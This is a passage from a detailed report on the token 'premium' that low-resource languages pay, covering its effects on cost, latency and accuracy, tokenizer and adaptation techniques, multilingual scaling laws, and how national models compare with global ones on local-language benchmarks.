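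Somide estimates that a customer-service assistant answering a million requests a month on GPT-5 would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. The Amharic figure is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that both languages need the same number of words. Using the ratio of 5.91 gives about $1.08 million.

Models also produce answers one token at a time, so an Amharic answer takes about six times as long to appear at the same number of tokens per second. The delay affects even a hospital that runs a downloadable model on its own machines and pays no per-token fee.

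Long conversations can make the cost difference larger than the premium. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated a conversation in which the program resends the entire history at every turn. With a French premium of 1.41, the French conversation passed 200,000 tokens at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French request cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

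The premium is also a poor guide for choosing between suppliers, because it doesn't measure how many tokens each supplier's tokenizer uses for English. Claude's current tokenizer gives French a premium of 1.45, lower than Qwen3's 1.56, but it used 84,000 tokens for the English news articles that other tokenizers encoded in 52,000 to 54,000. Serval therefore recommends comparing prices per document.

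### Falling prices

One reply is that falling AI prices will soon make the premium unimportant. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, by Roodman and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, costs would fall 7.4-fold in ln 7.4 / ln 13, or 0.78 years, so an Amharic speaker would pay today's English price in a little over nine months.

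The estimate depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. At the slower rate, a 7.4-fold fall would take about 20 months.

Falling prices help. Suppose a request costs 10 cents in English and 74 cents in Amharic. After a 13-fold fall, the prices are about 0.8 and 5.7 cents, and the difference shrinks from 64 cents to 5. A clinic that could not afford the service before may now be able to. But the Amharic request still costs 7.4 times as much, so the clinic's budget buys far fewer requests in Amharic than in English. Lower prices also don't increase the amount of Amharic text that fits into a context window.

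Speakers of low-resource languages may also benefit from falling prices later than the estimate implies. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures costs on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Much of the fall in cost comes from newer, cheaper models reaching scores that once required an expensive one. A cheap model that matches an older, expensive one in English may still be much worse in Amharic, so Amharic speakers would have to keep paying for the expensive one. *HealMed* found such differences between downloadable models with similar overall scores.

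### Do more tokens mean worse answers?

If splitting words into fragments also makes a model less accurate, speakers pay more for worse answers. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, looked for such an effect in 16 African languages. They gave models multiple-choice questions in five subjects and, for each of 10 models and each subject, fitted a straight line:

accuracy = a + b × F

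A negative b means that accuracy is lower in languages with more tokens per word. All 50 slopes were negative, but only 24 were statistically significant. After correction for multiple tests, 12 remained significant, and in those, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each additional token per word. The 50 slopes all come from the same few languages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 50 independent results would be.

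Somide found no such relationship for GPT-4o in 15 African languages. The correlation between premium and accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship. GPT-4o scored 59% in Amharic, which had by far the highest premium, but 37% in Wolof, which had a premium of only 1.52. These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Lundin and colleagues, who found a significant slope for GPT-4o in only one of the five subjects, and it was no longer significant after the correction. Da Silva and Eicher's tests of newer models also showed no clear connection between token counts and comprehension.

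The main difficulty is that languages with little training text tend to have both high fertility and low accuracy. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of fertility on accuracy from the effect of scarce training text. Comparing tokenizers within one language removes some of the differences between languages. *LAMB* (2026) did this for Latin with 12 tokenizers and found a correlation of −0.94 between fertility and accuracy at identifying parts of speech. But the models' training texts also differed, and the paper's new model scored best despite having the highest fertility of the models built for Latin.

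Training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers would give better evidence. Lundin and colleagues cite such experiments in European languages, in which the choice of tokenizer affected performance. Tokenization therefore probably does affect performance in some cases, but a shortage of training text is a better explanation for Wolof's low score.

The data don't support Somide's conclusion that developers can switch to a cheaper tokenizer without a predictable loss of quality. The comparison is between languages within GPT-4o, but switching tokenizers usually means switching to another model, which may be better or worse at Amharic.

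### Ways to lower the premium

The most direct remedy is to train a new tokenizer on more text in the language before training the model. Serval tested this with small tokenizers for French and English, keeping the vocabulary at 50,000 tokens and the amount of training text constant. Raising the French share of that text from zero to 25% lowered the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it to 75% cut the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. A modest share of the training text brings most of the benefit, at least when only two languages share the vocabulary.

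When a tokenizer covers more languages, making it more efficient for one often makes it less efficient for another. Serval, of the company Baracoda AI Labs, also built a full-size French-English tokenizer. It needed 11.5% fewer tokens than Mistral's for French, but about 30% more for Spanish and 38% more for German.

Training on more text in a language does not always make its tokenization more efficient. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes developers who kept increasing the share of Nepali in their training text, but the number of tokens per word hardly changed. The cause was a fixed rule that divides the text into word-like chunks before BPE begins. BPE cannot merge across chunk boundaries, however much Nepali it is trained on. The developers found the fault in an afternoon, much less time than they spent collecting the extra text.

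Câmara suggests that a vocabulary built for one language of the Global South may help others. Tucano, a Brazilian model with a tokenizer trained on Portuguese, gave 11 of 13 languages in Latin script a lower premium than any of the six global tokenizers tested. For Guarani, the premium was 1.61, compared with 2.11 on the best global tokenizer. Shared Spanish and Portuguese spelling conventions may explain part of this. Câmara has a commercial interest in the argument, having founded LUA Vision, which develops language models and is designing its own tokenizer.

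The tokenizer failed on other scripts, replacing up to half of the text with a single "unknown" token. The 13 languages also exclude Vietnamese, Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, which use the Latin script but produced the same failure. With these four included, Tucano had the lowest premium in 11 of 17 languages.

Guarani's premium is lower on Tucano, but Guarani text may not take fewer tokens, because the premium divides by the English count and Tucano encodes English inefficiently. Portuguese takes 0.64 times as many tokens as English on Tucano, compared with 1.15 times on OpenAI's tokenizer. If both tokenizers split Portuguese into the same number of tokens, Tucano uses 1.8 times as many tokens as OpenAI's for English (1.15 / 0.64) and about 37% more for Guarani. Guarani would take fewer tokens on Tucano only if Tucano encoded Portuguese in at least 27% fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokenizer, a much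 larger saving than Serval achieved for French. The lower premium therefore probably reflects Tucano's inefficient encoding of English more than any advantage for Guarani.

Some models do without a fixed vocabulary. ByT5 reads bytes and CANINE reads characters, so neither favours the common words of one language, but both have to process much longer sequences in every language, including English. Reading bytes also leaves some inequality, since an Amharic character takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter. The Byte Latent Transformer shortens the sequences by grouping bytes, starting a new group where the next byte is hard to predict. This could still produce more groups in a language that the model predicts poorly.

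Developers who adapt an existing model can add tokens to its vocabulary. The model represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it learned in training, so a new token starts without one. Without retraining the model, Churchill and Skiena calculated embeddings for characters that the tokenizer had split into several tokens. In 12 languages, a small Llama model's internal state at the last layer was often similar for the original and shortened token sequences, which suggests that it processed them in much the same way. They did not test whether the model's answers stayed as good.

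Developers usually train the new embeddings by continuing pretraining on local text. The reduction in token counts varies widely. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer and lowered the premium only from 1.56 to 1.43. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a larger gain for an Indian model, whose average over eight languages fell from 3.55 to 2.18 tokens per word. The reduction was 47% for Gujarati and 19% for Hindi, which the original tokenizer already handled best. A larger extension of 64,000 tokens lowered the average further, but the developers rejected it because it required a second table of embeddings and made the result worse for one language.

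## How a language-specific model is built and what limits it

Changing the vocabulary is only one step in fitting a model to a language. Developers can train a model from scratch, or they can take an existing model and continue its pretraining, only fine-tune it, or leave it unchanged and translate questions into English and answers back. The best choice depends mainly on how much text is available in the language.

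### Four routes

To train a model from scratch, developers need a very large amount of text and a lot of computing power. They build a tokenizer from the text, start with a model whose internal numbers are random, pretrain it and then fine-tune it. They can design every part of the model and know exactly what went into it. If they have too little text, the model memorises much of it and handles new text badly.

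Continued pretraining starts from an open model, one that anyone can download and modify. Developers pick a model that already has some ability in the language and resume its pretraining on local text, usually with some English mixed in to preserve its English. They then fine-tune it. The adapted model is better at the language than the original. But the new training changes the same internal numbers that held the earlier learning, so the model may get worse at other languages or lose some of its safety training.

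Developers can skip the new pretraining and only fine-tune an open model on examples in the language, which speakers write or developers translate. Fine-tuning fills few gaps in vocabulary or knowledge, so the model's answers may read well but be wrong. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) describes experiments in fine-tuning Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models on a growing number of languages. Adding languages generally helped or did no harm, except in the smallest model. The models did almost as well in high-resource languages without fine-tuning examples in those languages, but they often needed such examples for low-resource languages.

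The translation route uses an existing model unchanged. A translation system turns the user's question into English, the model answers in English, and the system translates the answer back. The service improves whenever the model does, but it needs decent translation in both directions. If the first translation distorts the question, the model answers the wrong question, and the user may not notice.

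*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared training from scratch with continued pretraining in eight languages, using models with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models that started from a multilingual base did better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A base trained better or for longer would probably keep its lead longer. At two tokens per word, 144 billion tokens is about 72 billion words, which few languages have online.

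### How languages help and hinder each other

A multilingual model uses the same parameters for all its languages, so what it learns from Spanish about word order or the world can help it predict Catalan. This is called cross-lingual transfer. But each language also has its own words and rules, and the number of parameters is fixed, so beyond some point every added language leaves less capacity for the others.

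*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "curse of multilinguality" for the loss of accuracy when a model of fixed size is trained on too many languages. Conneau and colleagues trained models of the same size on 7 to 100 languages and tested how well they could judge whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved the results, especially in low-resource languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% for the 7-language model and 67.7% for the 100-language one. A larger model trained on 30 languages did as well as the original trained on 7. An even larger model trained on 100 languages still did worse, which Conneau and colleagues attribute to keeping the vocabulary the same size as the model grew.

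Developers can also change how often each language appears in training. Conneau and colleagues sampled each language in proportion to its amount of text raised to the power of 0.3. If English has 1,000 times as much text as Swahili, English then appears only about eight times as often (1,000^0.3 ≈ 7.9). This helps Swahili at the expense of English, but it also repeats the Swahili text about 126 times for every pass through the English.

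*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) measured the gains and losses from adding other languages separately. The researchers trained more than 10,000 small models for 252 languages, with 1 million to 1 billion tokens in each target language. They then added text from ten other languages, either the most similar or the least similar, and calculated how much extra text in the target language would have had the same effect.

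For languages with 1 million tokens of text, adding text in similar languages helped, at best, as much as enlarging the language's own corpus by 33%. Adding text in dissimilar languages helped as much as enlarging it by 22%. Similar grammar explained much more of the benefit than shared vocabulary did. For languages with 1 billion tokens, adding 1 billion tokens in other languages did as much harm as removing 63% of the language's own text, or 88% in the smallest models.

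The gain for low-resource languages is real but small in absolute terms, since a third of a million tokens is about as much text as a few books. Chang and colleagues note that collecting more text in the language itself may be more practical. The finding of losses is harder to apply to current models because the largest model in the study had about 45 million parameters, while even small chatbots now have billions, and the losses shrank as the models grew.

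In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found almost no "curse of multilinguality" (worse performance in each language as more are added) in models with 3 billion parameters. They kept the amount of English constant and increased the number of languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages appeared in proportion to their amount of text, the model's loss (its average prediction error) in English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When the smaller languages appeared more often, the loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the curse more to limited capacity and the poor quality of text in the smallest languages than to the number of languages.

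This is good evidence that adding small languages need not harm a model's English, but weaker evidence that the model learned those languages, since most of them received very little training in the proportional setup. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) likewise describes the curse as mainly a problem of small models, which are also the ones that a school or clinic can afford to run on its own machines.

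Training a model on a second language helps some languages more than others. Longpre and colleagues scored pairs of languages by training one model on equal amounts of both. A score of zero means the second language neither helped nor hindered, so the model needed twice as many tokens as a one-language model to predict the target language equally well. Negative scores mean the second language hindered learning. It usually did, but less when the languages shared a script, with an average score of −0.23 for those pairs and −0.39 for others. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Most of the scores are estimates, because the team measured only 80 pairs directly.

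Foroutan and colleagues also found that, surprisingly, English worked about as well as Russian as the main supporting language for a group of Slavic languages, until it took up half the training text. Above that share, when the smaller languages had little text left, Russian was slightly better. A mix of English and Russian worked best.

### A formula for adding languages

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Longpre and colleagues fitted one that also includes the number of languages:

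L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in the language of interest. L∞ is the error that remains even with unlimited size and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error from too small a model, and the third is the error from too little text. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. Adding languages makes the shortage of parameters worse, because φ is 0.11, but slightly eases the shortage of text through transfer, because ψ is −0.04.

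To quadruple the number of languages without losing quality, developers need 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text in total. That is about 32% less text per language (2.74 / 4 = 0.685). Quadrupling three times, from one language to 64, would cut the text needed per language to about a third of the original amount (0.685³ = 0.32), if the formula holds that far.

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or 3.8. Training four separate models of the original size would take four times the original compute, so sharing a model saves very little compute. It mainly saves text, which low-resource languages lack. The calculation assumes an equal amount of text in every language and no repetition, which is far from true of real collections.

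*ShapleyLaw* (2026) presents a related formula that predicts a language's loss from the total transfer it receives from the others. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, extended the approach to models that store many blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only one of them for each token at each layer. This gives the model more room for languages with little extra computation per token. Going from 12 to 200 languages raised the loss in the original 12 by 0.080 in a model without experts and by 0.014, or 83% less, in a model with 32 experts. The main experiments used models with fewer than 600 million active parameters.

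Dag and colleagues also show that an average can hide losses in individual languages. They estimate that a model expanded from 50 to 200 languages needs 1.92 times the original compute to regain its old average, but 32 of the original 50 languages would still be worse off than before. Restoring all of them would take 2.32 times the original compute. A developer who reports only the average would have no reason to use the extra compute.

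### When a language runs out of text

For most languages, changing the model's size cannot make up for the lack of text. Chang and colleagues found text in 1,572 languages across 24 sources. Of these languages, 1,329 had at least 100,000 tokens, largely because of Bible translations, but only 252 had at least 1.5 million and 28 had at least a billion. Web collections have grown since 2023, but training a model from scratch overtook continued pretraining of an existing model only after more than 100 billion tokens.

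The simplest response is to train on the same text several times. Longpre and colleagues estimate how much new text this is worth:

effective tokens = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(R − 1))) / λ]

U is the number of different tokens available, R is the number of passes through them, and λ determines how quickly repetition loses its value. The first pass counts in full and each later one counts for less. The total never exceeds the equivalent of U × (1 + 1/λ) new tokens. With an illustrative λ of 0.25, five passes through 100 million tokens count as about 353 million new ones, and no number of passes can count as more than 500 million.

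*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how a model that trains on the same text for long enough starts memorising it instead of generalising, and its error on new text rises. A few passes through good text can still work better than one pass through mixed text. German has enough text for developers to be selective, and in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models did better after 3.6 passes through 28 billion tokens of carefully selected text than after a single pass through 100 billion tokens of more varied text.

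Developers can also mix a small corpus into a much larger one in other languages. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives the number of passes over the small corpus as the language's share of the training run, times the length of the run in tokens, divided by the size of the corpus. If a language has 50 million tokens and makes up 1% of a 100-billion-token run, the model sees each of its texts 20 times. Raising the share to 5% increases this to 100 times.

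Translated text adds volume, examples of words in use and general knowledge that nobody has written down in the language. It doesn't add local history, idioms or ways of arguing, and it carries over the translator's mistakes. It also requires a good translator, which the languages with the least text usually lack. Text generated by another language model has the same weakness, because a model that works poorly in a language can't produce much good text in it. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) adds that synthetic text needs strict quality control to avoid "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output get worse.

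### BYOL: a route for each amount of text

*BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"), a 2026 paper by Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues at Microsoft, builds a procedure around these limits. It sorts languages by how many words they have in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages.

| Tier | Words of web text | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-low-resource | Up to 5 million | Translation into English and back |
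| Low-resource | 5 million to 2 billion | Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning |
| Mid-resource | 2 to 100 billion | Fine-tuning |
| High-resource | Over 100 billion | Fine-tuning |

Zamir and colleagues tried continued pretraining on Chichewa, spoken in Malawi, and on Māori. To choose a base model for Chichewa, they had three open models translate English sentences into Chichewa and back, then compared the result with the original. Google's Gemma 3 scored 11.0 on BLEU, which measures matching word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other two scored just over 3. The method needs no Chichewa test set, but it can't show whether the Chichewa translation reads well.

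The training text had three equal parts: Chichewa web pages cleaned up and rewritten by GPT-5, educational text machine-translated from English, and educational text in English. The text totaled 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori, and the models were trained on it four times over. The next table shows the finished chat models' average results across all benchmarks and their results on professionally translated exam questions. The numbers after the model names are billions of parameters.

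| Model | Chichewa, average | Chichewa, exam questions | Māori, average | Māori, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 35.1 |
| BYOL, 4 | 50.9 | 53.6 | 48.4 | 47.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 | 44.5 | 55.0 | 42.8 | 43.5 |
| BYOL, 12 | 55.5 | 66.2 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 49.9 | 62.6 | 45.5 | 54.6 |

Adaptation raised the averages by 9 to 14 points. On average, the adapted model with 4 billion parameters beat the original Gemma with 27 billion, and smaller models run on cheaper hardware. On the exam questions, however, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma did better than the small adapted model in both languages and better than both adapted models in Māori.

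The team also trained the small Chichewa model on different mixtures of text before any fine-tuning. Its average score was 40.0 without adaptation and 48.8 after training on raw Chichewa web text. Cleaning the text raised the score to 49.4, adding English raised it to 49.6, and adding the translations raised it to 51.8. The raw text therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain. Most of the benchmarks were machine translations, so part of the 2.2-point gain from translated text may only reflect training on machine-translated Chichewa.

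### What an adapted model inherits

An adapted model inherits the base model's knowledge and gaps, along with its tokenizer unless developers extend it. The quality of the base still affects the model after adaptation. Before fine-tuning, the adapted 12-billion-parameter Chichewa model scored 57.3 and the 4-billion-parameter one scored 51.8, although both had trained on the same Chichewa text. The larger base also had less to gain, improving by 6.6 points compared with 11.9 for the smaller one.

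Safety training can get lost on the way. On ToxiGen, an English test of how models deal with toxic statements, the small Gemma scored 81.5, and the Chichewa model made from it scored 42.5. The Chichewa model had also become worse in many other languages. Zamir and colleagues repaired most of this by merging the two models, which works because they have the same structure and a common origin. Each parameter of the merged model is a weighted average:

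merged = 0.4 × Gemma's chat version + 0.6 × Chichewa model

The figures in the table above are for merged models. The merged model scored 77.6 on ToxiGen and recovered nearly all of its ability in other languages, but the safety tests were all in English. Zamir and colleagues acknowledge that merging probably doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in other languages. A Malawian ministry that adopted such a model would have to test whether it refuses dangerous requests in Chichewa.

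### Answering through English

Zamir and colleagues consider direct training infeasible for languages with fewer than 5 million words online. Their example is Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. They trained a translation system on the bilingual debates of Nunavut's legislature, news articles, children's books and synthetic sentence pairs. It scored 32.8 on BLEU when translating into English and 16.3 into Inuktitut, compared with 29.2 and 11.9 for Microsoft's commercial translator.

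GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 lost more than half of their accuracy when the exam questions were in Inuktitut instead of English. Translating the questions into English first raised accuracy by 11.5 to 14.6 percentage points, but the models still scored well below their English results. The questions were multiple choice, so the test did not include translating answers back into Inuktitut. Nunavut is also an unusually favourable case, because few languages with so little text have a legislature that publishes its debates in them.

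A capable model can do the translating itself. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested this by asking eight models 50 questions in Kazakh and Mongolian. The questions covered general facts, reasoning, technology, and Kazakh and Mongolian culture. The models either answered directly or translated the question into English, answered in English and translated the answer back. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness. The table gives the scores as percentages of the maximum.

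| Models | English | Kazakh, direct | Kazakh, via English | Mongolian, direct | Mongolian, via English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 79.7 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

Working through English raised the two Chinese models' scores by 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian. The five models trained mainly on English did slightly worse. Beibitkhan suggests that they already rely on English internally, so spelling out the steps adds nothing. These differences are small for a test of 50 questions, and a different set could change them. Working through English also made answers much shorter, from an average of 128 words to 79 in Kazakh.

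The eight models scored an average of 13.8 points lower in Kazakh than in English and 16.7 points lower in Mongolian. Much of the gap comes from Aya Expanse, which often answered in Kyrgyz when asked in Kazakh. Without that model, the gaps shrink to about 6 and 8 points. The mistake also shows a risk of training on closely related languages such as Kazakh and Kyrgyz, because a model with too little text in one may answer in the other.

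### Which languages can support a model of their own

The results favour a single-language model only where text is plentiful. High-resource languages have the most to lose from sharing a small model, and they have enough text to train one alone. *TabiBERT* (2025), a paper on a Turkish model, cites the curse of multilinguality as a reason to build models for one language or a family of related ones. About 36 billion different tokens would be enough to meet the threshold of 144 billion if the first four passes through a text were worth nearly as much as new text.

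The Chichewa web text in BYOL's training mixture came to about 144 million tokens, a thousandth of the lowest crossover point that Longpre and colleagues found. It was enough to improve Gemma 3 considerably because Gemma had already learned from many other languages. The Chichewa text alone could not have produced a comparable model. Inuktitut speakers depend even more on training in other languages, since the model that answers them works in English.

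A national programme that trains a model only on the official language may get good results in that language, but it gives developers nothing to build on for minority languages. If the model is large, adding text in a minority language would do little harm to its performance in the official language, and training on related languages could improve its performance in the minority language. The model would still need some text in the minority language, and evaluators would have to check its score in that language as well as its average across languages.

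## Whether national models serve their speakers better than global ones

The strongest global models usually beat national models, even on questions about the national model's own country. National models do about as well as global models of similar size, and sometimes slightly better. They are therefore most useful to people who cannot use the strongest global models, for example because of the price or because their data must stay in the country.

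### Exam questions from six countries

Chae and colleagues at Seoul National University asked ten models multiple-choice questions in six languages. They took 100 to 227 questions per language from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources. One Korean question asks which of four festivals was not a major holiday under the Joseon dynasty. The table compares GPT-4o with models built in or for each region, by percentage of correct answers.

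| Language | Home model | Home model's score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| Korean | HyperCLOVA X | 71.7 | 87.6 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4 | 95.1 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8 | 72.7 |

Only Qwen2 beat GPT-4o. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored the same in Chinese as its 72-billion-parameter version, so size can't explain its lead. The Chinese questions came from C-Eval, a public test on which Alibaba reports Qwen's results, so familiarity with this type of question may have helped.

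The models date from 2024 and differ greatly in size. The Thai and Nordic models have 8 billion parameters, while GPT-4o is grouped with models above 70 billion. Among the models with 8 billion or fewer, LG's Exaone led in Korean with 44.8%, followed by the small Qwen2 with 42.8% and Llama 3 with 37.9%. Typhoon, which adapts Llama 3 to Thai, scored 1.3 points below the original in Thai, and the Nordic adaptation scored 1 point below it in Norwegian, but these differences amount to three questions at most.

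Fifteen native speakers also rated the models' written answers and stories from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced them. Typhoon's Thai answers scored 3.0 for fluency, compared with 1.0 for Llama 3. But they scored 3.0 for fit with Thai society and culture, compared with 3.5 for Llama 3. The adaptation seems to have improved the model's written Thai but not its knowledge of Thailand.

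HyperCLOVA X did much better in these ratings than on the exam questions. Its Korean answers scored 4.5 for fluency and 4.3 for cultural fit, while GPT-4o's scored 4.4 and 4.8. When the models continued a passage from a Korean novel, HyperCLOVA X scored higher for cultural fit, 4.7 to GPT-4o's 4.3. Each language had only two or three raters on average, and agreement between them was only fair to moderate, so differences of a few tenths mean little. Still, the ratings suggest that a Korean speaker would have noticed less difference between the two models than the 16-point gap on exams implies.

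### Local knowledge and language skills

A model may fail a question about Polish history in Polish because it lacks the information or because it handles Polish poorly. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in about 80 models and 13 languages. They used general questions, which require no local knowledge, and local questions about subjects such as a country's history, law and customs. The models answered both kinds in the local language and in English.

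Accuracy on general questions isn't directly comparable with accuracy on local ones, because one set may be harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a difficulty b for each question and an ability θ for each model, which could differ by language and type of question:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and the left side is its log-odds. The formula puts all the abilities on one scale, so they can be subtracted from each other:

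GlobalGap = θ(general, local language) − θ(general, English)

LocalGap = θ(local, local language) − θ(local, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

The GlobalGap measures how much better or worse a model handles the local language than English. The LocalGap combines that difference with any benefit of asking about a country in its own language. The KnowledgeGap is that benefit alone, calculated by subtracting the GlobalGap from the LocalGap.

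The GlobalGap averaged −0.79 in log-odds and was never positive. At that average, a model that answers 70% of a set of equally difficult general questions correctly in English (log-odds of about 0.85) would answer about 51% correctly in the local language (log-odds of about 0.06).

On local questions, this disadvantage was much smaller or disappeared. In Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish and Dutch, the GlobalGap averaged −0.76 and the LocalGap only −0.07. At these averages, a model that scores 70% in English would score about 52% in the local language on general questions and about 69% on local ones. In Chinese and French, models on average answered local questions better in the local language than in English. The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations.

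Models built in a region had a larger advantage in its language:

| Models and language | LocalGap, models from the region | LocalGap, other models | KnowledgeGap, models from the region | KnowledgeGap, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Chinese models, Chinese | +1.07 | +0.28 | +1.44 | +0.74 |
| Two Emirati models, Arabic | +0.82 | −0.12 | +1.25 | +0.65 |
| Three French models, French | +0.70 | +0.38 | +1.05 | +0.75 |

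The Emirati models are the most clearly national of these models, since people use Chinese and French models such as Qwen and Mistral worldwide. Two models built for Europe as a whole had no such advantage in the KnowledgeGap in French, Polish, Dutch or Greek. Training for a particular language may therefore matter more than where the developers are.

This is good evidence that local training helps a model use local knowledge in the local language, but it does not show that national models give better answers than global ones. Each LocalGap compares a model's answers in the local language with its own answers in English. A model that answers 60% of local questions correctly in Arabic and 40% in English has a LocalGap of 0.81, about the same as the Emirati models. A model that answers 85% correctly in both has a LocalGap of zero but serves Arabic speakers much better. Zhang and colleagues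 also found a positive LocalGap in most languages for the four commercial models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The method probably overstates the KnowledgeGap as well, because translation can make questions less clear. The general questions were translated from English, so any loss of clarity would lower scores in the local language. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the local questions into English, so any loss there would lower the English scores. Both effects would make the KnowledgeGap larger. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers discard poor English translations, which should limit the second effect. Poor translations would affect all models, though, so they don't easily explain why Emirati models have a larger advantage in Arabic than other models do.

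Five adapted models all did better on local questions in their target language than in English, with LocalGaps ranging from +0.14 for PersianMind to +0.75 for a version of Poland's Bielik. Compared with the general models' average, the KnowledgeGap was 0.32 to 0.44 higher for the Polish model and two Greek ones, but 0.16 lower for PersianMind and for AceGPT, an Arabic model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptation added local knowledge in Greek and Polish but mainly improved language skills in Persian and Arabic. Weaker English after adaptation could also account for part of the change.

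Earlier research seems to point the other way. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) found that models often answered questions about a country better in English than in its main language. But the facts tested came from English Wikipedia and Wikidata, a related database, so English text already covered many of them. The questions concerned the dates of wars and leaders' births and the locations of monuments and national parks, so a model could do well on them and still know little about Indian inheritance law or Japanese funeral customs. Most of the models were also old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

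### South Korea's models against the global leaders

South Korea launched a national project in June 2025 to build models that perform at least 95% as well as the leading global ones, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. By September 2026, the government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation and whether to start a separate project for more advanced models.

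*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares three of the Korean models with global ones on 287 questions in Korean. The questions are based on exams in Korean language and culture, the licensed professions and technical trades, but are harder. Some require the model to judge whether a rule applies to a case, and others require it to decide which of several possible rules applies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

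| Model | Origin | One rule to apply | Competing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | US | 91.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | US | 92.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | China | 76.9 | 68.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 64.1 | 60.3 |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | 56.4 | 37.3 |
| K-EXAONE | South Korea | 50.0 | 45.5 |
| Solar Open | South Korea | 41.0 | 28.2 |

These results exaggerate the Korean models' weakness. Kim and colleagues started only with questions that at least two of the three Korean models had answered incorrectly, and they did not filter questions by the other models' errors. On all 7,340 original exam questions, the three Korean models gave 5,808 wrong answers in total, an accuracy of about 74%. GPT-5.4 answered 118 of 150 sampled questions correctly, or 79%. The sample is small and has a different mix of exams, but it suggests a much smaller gap on ordinary exam questions. The Korean models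 are also older than GPT-6.1 Sol, and their developers have since released new versions.

Size doesn't explain the whole gap. Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. SK Telecom's A.X K1 is larger, with 519 billion parameters and 33 billion used for each token, but it did far worse.

A shortage of Korean knowledge explains only part of the difference. When Kim and colleagues gave the models the facts they needed, all but Aya Expanse, an older multilingual model, answered at least 83% of the one-rule questions correctly. More errors remained on the questions with competing rules. In a set of questions that required the same knowledge but increasingly difficult reasoning, misapplied knowledge accounted for 37% of the Korean models' errors at the easiest level and 77% at the hardest. More Korean text alone would probably not fix these errors, because the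 models had the relevant knowledge but misapplied it.

Researchers at Seoul National University tested other Korean models on 9,396 items in Korean, according to Seo (2026), in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*. Foreign models came first in all seven areas:

| Area | Best foreign model | Best Korean model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 99.1 | 95.4 |
| Advanced science | 97.8 | 88.5 |
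| Understanding literature | 98.8 | 86.7 |
| Mathematics | 96.3 | 82.2 |
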